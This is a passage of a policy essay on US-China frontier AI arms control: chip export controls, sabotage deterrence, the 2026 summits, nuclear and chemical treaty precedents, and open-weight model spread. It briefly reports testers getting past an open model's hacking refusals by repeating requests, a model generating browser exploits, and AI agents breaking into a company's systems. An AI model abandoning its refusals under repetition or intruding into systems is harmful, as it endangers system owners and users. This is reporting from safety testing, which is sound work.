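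| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would raise the advantage in 2027 from six times to 12 times. By 2030 its effect would depend heavily on China's own factories. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance faster. If he is right, the threat to tighten controls gets weaker each time Washington carries it out, which gives the United States a reason to bargain early.

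Beijing also has reasons to doubt any offer to lift the controls. American officials defend them as essential to keeping the lead, and governments do not usually trade away what they consider essential. Washington could also lift the controls, wait for China to slow down, and then restore them.

Recent American policy makes such a promise harder to believe. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and three months later it said it would allow them. It later licensed the more powerful H200. Days before Trump met Xi in November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, which makes sense if it expects Washington to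 cut the supply again.

The United States and China could reduce this doubt by taking small steps in turn. The United States could release a fixed number of chips each time China completed a step that inspectors could check, so that neither side had to trust the other with much at once. But every shipment would give China more computing power to use if it later broke the agreement, leaving the United States less time to respond.

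### Threatening sabotage

A state could also try to hold a rival back by threatening to wreck its AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes such a strategy. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The centre describes the strategy's three parts as non-proliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

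The deterrence part, called mutual assured AI malfunction, starts from the premise that a country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. To prevent this, its rivals would spy on the project, disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if that failed, perhaps attack its data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, so a leading country that expects this response has reason not to seek dominance, even without a treaty.

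The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government considering sabotage must therefore judge how close its rival is to succeeding. That is difficult if, as Rhodium Group suggests, recursive self-improvement is a spectrum and not a single threshold. The government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting early could start a war over an ordinary training run.

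The threat also has to be believable. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, D the loss from being dominated, q the chance that sabotage leads to war, and W the loss from that war. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if

s × D > q × W

With invented values of s = 0.5, D = 10, q = 0.2 and W = 20, the left side of the inequality is 5 and the right side is 4, so the threat is just believable. If the rival spreads its work over several sites and s falls to 0.3, the left side drops to 3, which is less than 4, and the threat becomes a bluff. Better algorithms would make it easier to spread the work out, so deterrence by sabotage would probably weaken over time.

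Bauschard describes how the same incentives could lead to conflict. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. To China, he writes, a very large American lead could look "like a closing window". This supports the claim that rivals would consider sabotage but undermines the hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

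Sabotage could still help enforce an agreement. If governments thought a renewed race would be close to suicidal, they might find a threat to disable one secret project more believable than a threat to restart the race. But fear of sabotage would make states even more reluctant to admit inspectors.

### Beginning with communication

Erica Lonergan's proposal asks for much less. In early November, she looked at the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed on in September. She points out that they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and that they include no enforcement or verification. She does not consider them arms control and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures.

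Her argument requires only modest common interest. The United States and China are competing fiercely over AI, but both worry about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Communication could lower the risk of accidental escalation without either country giving up a capability. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese network by mistake, Beijing might think the American government was responsible, and a prompt explanation could stop it from retaliating.

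The main weakness of such measures is that they leave the race as it is. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so a warning would be useful only if the other side could check it.

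Some American think tanks want the talks to prepare for limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments use them to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare verification measures. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggests that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

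### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced no limit on AI development. By September, the Chinese government was writing that the two countries could "continue their dialogue on AI", so officials had evidently begun discussing it.

Fears of catastrophic risk had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

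Both sides put the results in writing after Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version is almost the same but uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also expected a meeting by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported an agreement to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

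Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to keep competing while they worked to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

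The new chip rule came out a few days later, just before the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. Euronews (2026) put the two leaders' different emphases in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*. Xinhua (2026) announced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship.

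Trump also spoke of guardrails for AI, though reports differ on the wording. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails", while Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls them "joint guardrails" and notes that Trump gave no details. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

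| Commitment or claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| Humans must keep control of AI | China's written accounts, September and November |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
| Some guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks, 19 November |
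| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview, 20 November |

Bessent's claim would go well beyond the 2024 written agreement, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone switches the system on. Neither government can hold the other to a commitment until both publish the same text.

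### Which position the talks support

The talks fit Lonergan's position best. The two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, but set no limit on what either can build. This is fairly weak support, because people who think serious limits are impossible would also have expected such talks. The better test will come when one country has an embarrassing incident and must decide whether to report it.

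Amodei can point out that China kept talking after the United States tightened its chip controls just before a summit. Export controls and dialogue can therefore coexist, at least when the talks involve only small demands. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new controls to test the improvement in relations, and an agreement that required inspections would strain them much more. The talks also have not shown that Beijing would accept verified pacing.

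Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that China would cheat is also untested, since there is no limit for China to break. The evidence only partly supports their claim that Beijing strongly prefers arms control for AI. Xi has called for cooperation on safety, but neither the September outcomes nor the reports from Shenzhen include a Chinese proposal to cap frontier development.

No one has tried Goldstein and Salib's trade either. Washington tightened the controls in November but did not publicly offer to relax them in return for mutual pacing. Deterrence by sabotage would be hard to observe even if it were working, because a government that held back out of fear would have little reason to say so.

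These writers disagree mostly about what China would do if the United States proposed a limit on frontier AI. In 2026 Trump resisted such limits, so supporters of an agreement would have to overcome reluctance in Washington before anyone could learn how China would respond.

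## Limiting the spread of AI to further states and companies

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit frontier AI, companies in other countries could continue developing it. The two governments would then need the cooperation of states outside the deal, which non-proliferation agreements are meant to secure. These agreements differ from limits between rivals such as the INF Treaty, under which each side gave up missiles because the other did. A non-proliferation agreement lets a few states keep what all the others promise not to acquire, so the others want something in return for accepting a lasting inequality.

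### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get the right to use peaceful nuclear technology and help in doing so. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get a bomb and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and no penalty for delay.

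Many members of a non-proliferation agreement benefit most from their neighbours' abstaining too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb costs a state 3 to build and is worth 6 to it if its neighbour has one, but only 2 if not. The state gains 3 by building if its neighbour builds, but loses 1 by building if its neighbour verifiably abstains, in which case it needs no further payment to abstain. Frontier AI is harder to limit this way because much of its value is economic and doesn't depend on what the neighbour has. A state that expects its own AI industry to cost 3 and be worth 8 whatever its neighbour does will want at least 5 in compensation to stay out.

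The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives much of the credit to the great powers, which protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both dropped nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. If this is right, copying the treaty's text for AI would achieve little unless Washington and Beijing also made enforcement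 a priority.

The main source of resentment is incomplete disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than four fifths since the 1980s, but all five recognised powers still have their weapons, and China is building more. Indian officials used to call the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. States that remember this will probably be wary of an AI agreement that offers them a similar promise with no deadline.

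### What inspectors and suppliers can do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is older than the treaty it now helps enforce. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It can't punish violations itself; its 35-member board can only refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so an IAEA finding against an ally of one of them may result in no action.

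The bargain can also fail because the side offering benefits withdraws them. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. Critics in Washington had reasonable complaints about what the agreement left out, but any state considering a similar deal on AI will notice that Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was keeping to the agreement.

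Supplier states can restrict exports without waiting for buyers to agree. Article III of the NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the material involved is under IAEA safeguards. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members have no treaty but agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them.

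These controls have slowed the spread of nuclear technology but have not stopped it. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main rule because the United States wanted closer relations with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard such behaviour as a persistent weakness of non-proliferation, since companies want to sell and powerful states overlook violations by their friends. They add that pressure to relax controls grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the strict Western export control committee. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has used this to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

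### A precedent for private companies

The IAEA mostly deals with states and a small number of nuclear operators, while private companies build frontier AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for inspecting private companies. Its members declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors visit some of them. Each member government must pass laws that bind its companies. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with states outside it, which gave American chemical companies a commercial reason to support ratification.

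An AI agreement could adapt most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls. It could sort data centres by size, as the convention sorts chemicals by danger, and make access to advanced chips depend on membership. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the chemical convention as the two strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. The chemical convention bans chemical weapons for every member, whereas the NPT lets a few members keep nuclear weapons. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a ban on frontier AI that also applies to them.

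The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has about 100 inspectors for 193 member states. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state on as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host has no right to refuse. But according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, members don't use challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Syria joined in 2013, then used chemical weapons again and did not fully cooperate with inspectors. It eventually lost some of its rights as a member. The convention is therefore a good model for routine inspection of companies, but a weaker one for confronting a government.

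### Chips can be withheld, but weights can be copied

For now, chip production is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield (2025) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use product on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of leading chips.

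The United States came close to a worldwide supplier regime in January 2025, with a rule that sorted all countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule let close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, barred sales to countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, and restricted sales to a large middle group. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect. One reason to want a treaty is that when a single government drafts such a regime quickly, its successor can abandon it just as quickly.

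Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. A state that gives away a bomb no longer has it, and a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, keeps its own copy, and anyone with suitable chips can run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that publication is permanent. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or watch for misuse, and users can remove its safeguards. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

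The best of these open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. The table combines results from AISI and the American testing centre CAISI with two measurements by Epoch AI, the newer from *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured, and what | Open-weight models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability | The best since January 2026, as of May | 4 months on average |
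| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months, level with GPT-5.2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months, level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months, level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. The October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, so it isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing. Even so, six months is very little time to organise a worldwide agreement. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle to running these models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for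 the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. This helps the case for an agreement between the US and China, because the US government has authority over most of the companies with the best closed models, and the Chinese government over most of those with the best open ones. Together they could prevent most releases of dangerous weights without anyone else's consent, although they could not recall weights that are already public.

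It is uncertain whether either government would do so. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Also in July 2026, 32 American companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

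Some evidence supports that argument. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models so far does not cover open ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments would have to act on chips or on the decision to publish, because a file that anyone can download is not a chokepoint.

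### Four proposals and their terms

In spring 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts this but predicts a patchwork of institutions rather than a single agency.

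Belfield gives a more detailed plan for an IAEA for AI. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, share benefits and monitor compliance. It would first check what companies publish, and later audit the largest data centres. A companion Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, would bar members from selling large quantities of leading chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

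Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, mainly because of espionage fears and Chinese anger over chip controls. Such an agency could restrain the Gulf states, for example, but China would be unlikely to trust it to police an agreement with the United States. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and says that big improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling. That now looks like a serious problem, because in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that used less than 10^26 operations, which he had described as more than any training run had used at the time.

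*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) focuses more on what the other states would get. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep chips and dangerous models from non-members. The benefits might include cheap use of leading models, computing capacity reserved for a country's own needs, or cash. Governments would write the rules into their own laws, and a central organisation and fellow members would review compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips.

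O'Keefe warns that a state must not be able to take the benefits and then leave with them. This is easier to prevent with AI than with nuclear technology, because a company can cut off access to a model running on its own servers, whereas India kept the reactor that helped it build a bomb. But the recipient then has to depend on a foreign company for access. Free Chinese models also make the offer less valuable, since a state that can download a model six months behind the best one gains only those six months of progress from access to the best.

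The third proposal, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+, lets the leading powers keep developing AI while they agree on norms for using it, prevent its spread to others, and compensate the states they exclude. NPT+ requires much less inspection of the leading powers than a cap would. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it is also the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent, since great powers have never clearly accepted verified limits on developing an important weapon that had no substitute. They don't count the ban on germ weapons as an exception because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The INF Treaty also fits their claim, because both sides kept other missiles that could reach the same targets.

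NPT+ would be enough if the danger levelled off, for instance because researchers learned to build safe systems and had little reason to go beyond them. But its proponents acknowledge that if developers are tempted to take more risks with each new generation of models, reducing the number of developers only delays an accident. They also think there is probably no way to avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots. NPT+ is therefore a poor substitute for limits between Washington and Beijing if the main fear is losing control of AI, but a reasonable one if the main fear is terrorism.

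Andersson Sundén and colleagues examine how a treaty's inspectors should work, leaving aside whether the treaty is politically possible. At a research sprint in Uppsala, they analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. They propose a new organisation with a permanent network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong.

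The proposal's most original idea is an automatic challenge inspection, triggered by an anomaly in the data so that no government would have to accuse another. This addresses a failure of the chemical convention, but it would work only if false alarms were rare. If the network checked 2,000 data centres a month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 20 false alarms a month, and an inspectorate as large as the OPCW's could just about send five people to each. At 5 per cent there would be 100 a month, more than it could handle. Hiring would also be difficult, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A host state with a powerful ally could also still turn the inspectors away.

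### The case against the non-proliferation model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. AI is useful throughout the economy, so excluding states from it costs them far more than excluding them from nuclear technology.
2. Non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which needs an input that outsiders can't get elsewhere. AI has no such input, because chips leak, rivals learn to make them, and knowledge and models can be copied.
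3. A state either has a bomb or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no clear line to hold.
4. So governments should build on standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, instead of imitating the IAEA.

Klyman and Piliero reach a similar conclusion in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help design a drug or a nerve agent. They also stress how many private developers there are. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. They would limit how states use AI rather than try to contain the technology, and they cite the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea.

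The premise that AI is general-purpose is true, but it mainly makes an agreement harder to reach. The NPT also gave states access to a useful technology while keeping a dangerous part of it from them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the question is whether states can enjoy AI's benefits without possessing the underlying systems. Access over the internet makes that at least partly possible. Klyman and Piliero also overstate the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear technology. They say that extracting plutonium from used fuel has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to make fuel for power stations.

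Belfield's figures on chip suppliers are a fair reply to the claim that AI has no scarce input, and smuggling doesn't prove that chip controls are useless, any more than Khan's sales proved that centrifuge controls were. Copying is a much stronger objection. Chip controls restrict who can train the next model and how many copies a state can run, but they do little to stop a small group from using a model whose weights are already public. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that good open models would make chip controls less important, and the measurements from 2026 support that warning.

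Limiting the spread of AI can still help even if models gain value gradually. If the aim is to stay ahead, keeping others a few months behind may be enough, because old models quickly lose their importance. If the aim is to deny others a particular ability, such as breaking into hospital networks, there is a threshold, and the controls stop working once a public model crosses it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. This is a modest use of non-proliferation, and probably the most realistic one, because it requires only a delay.

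Hatz notes that many researchers respond to such criticisms by combining parts of several institutions. The critics' own proposals could easily be part of such a combination. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 already resembles the naval agreement, and the two governments could control chips as well. But rules of behaviour for states don't bind criminals who download a model, so they can't replace controls on what developers publish.

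### What two leaders would need from everyone else

When the leading AI states agree to limits, progress in other countries matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the NPT supported the cuts under START, because the superpowers might have wanted more warheads if they had faced more nuclear rivals. An AI pause would depend even more on limiting spread. A country one year behind the leaders may never catch up if they keep going at the same pace. If they stop and that country advances at half their old pace, it will catch up in two years, or sooner if published research helps it.

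Another deadline arises because training a given capability takes fewer chips each year. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 32,000 chips three months to train at the start of an agreement would take about 900 chips the same time two years later. At first, only a handful of states with very large data centres could train it, but within two years many states with a fairly ordinary data centre could too. The dates in the table follow from these assumptions and from the lag of open-weight models.

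| Who | What the leaders would need | By when | What they could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips or the machines to make them | A shared registry, and no large sales to states outside the agreement | Before the limit starts | Secure access to both markets |
| States with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Declared chips, and inspections | Within a year | More chips, and use of the best models |
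| Developers of open-weight models in other countries | No publication above an agreed level of capability | Within four to seven months | Early access to closed models for defence and research |
| All other states | Laws against large undeclared clusters | Within two years | Cheap AI services, and a say in the rules |

A universal treaty could not meet these deadlines. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to Belfield, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years from signature to enter into force. The leaders would have to begin with the few chip suppliers and add other states later. A very strict agreement would need wide membership much sooner. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, a limit that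 many universities and companies could exceed.

Some states would refuse, and the United States and China would then have to decide whether to stop supplying them with chips, perhaps even if they are friends. The history of nuclear exports suggests that both would be tempted to make exceptions. They could act faster on open weights, since each government can order its own companies not to publish a dangerous model. Neither has adopted a general rule like this, and an open-weight model that matches today's best closed models may be released by the middle of 2027.
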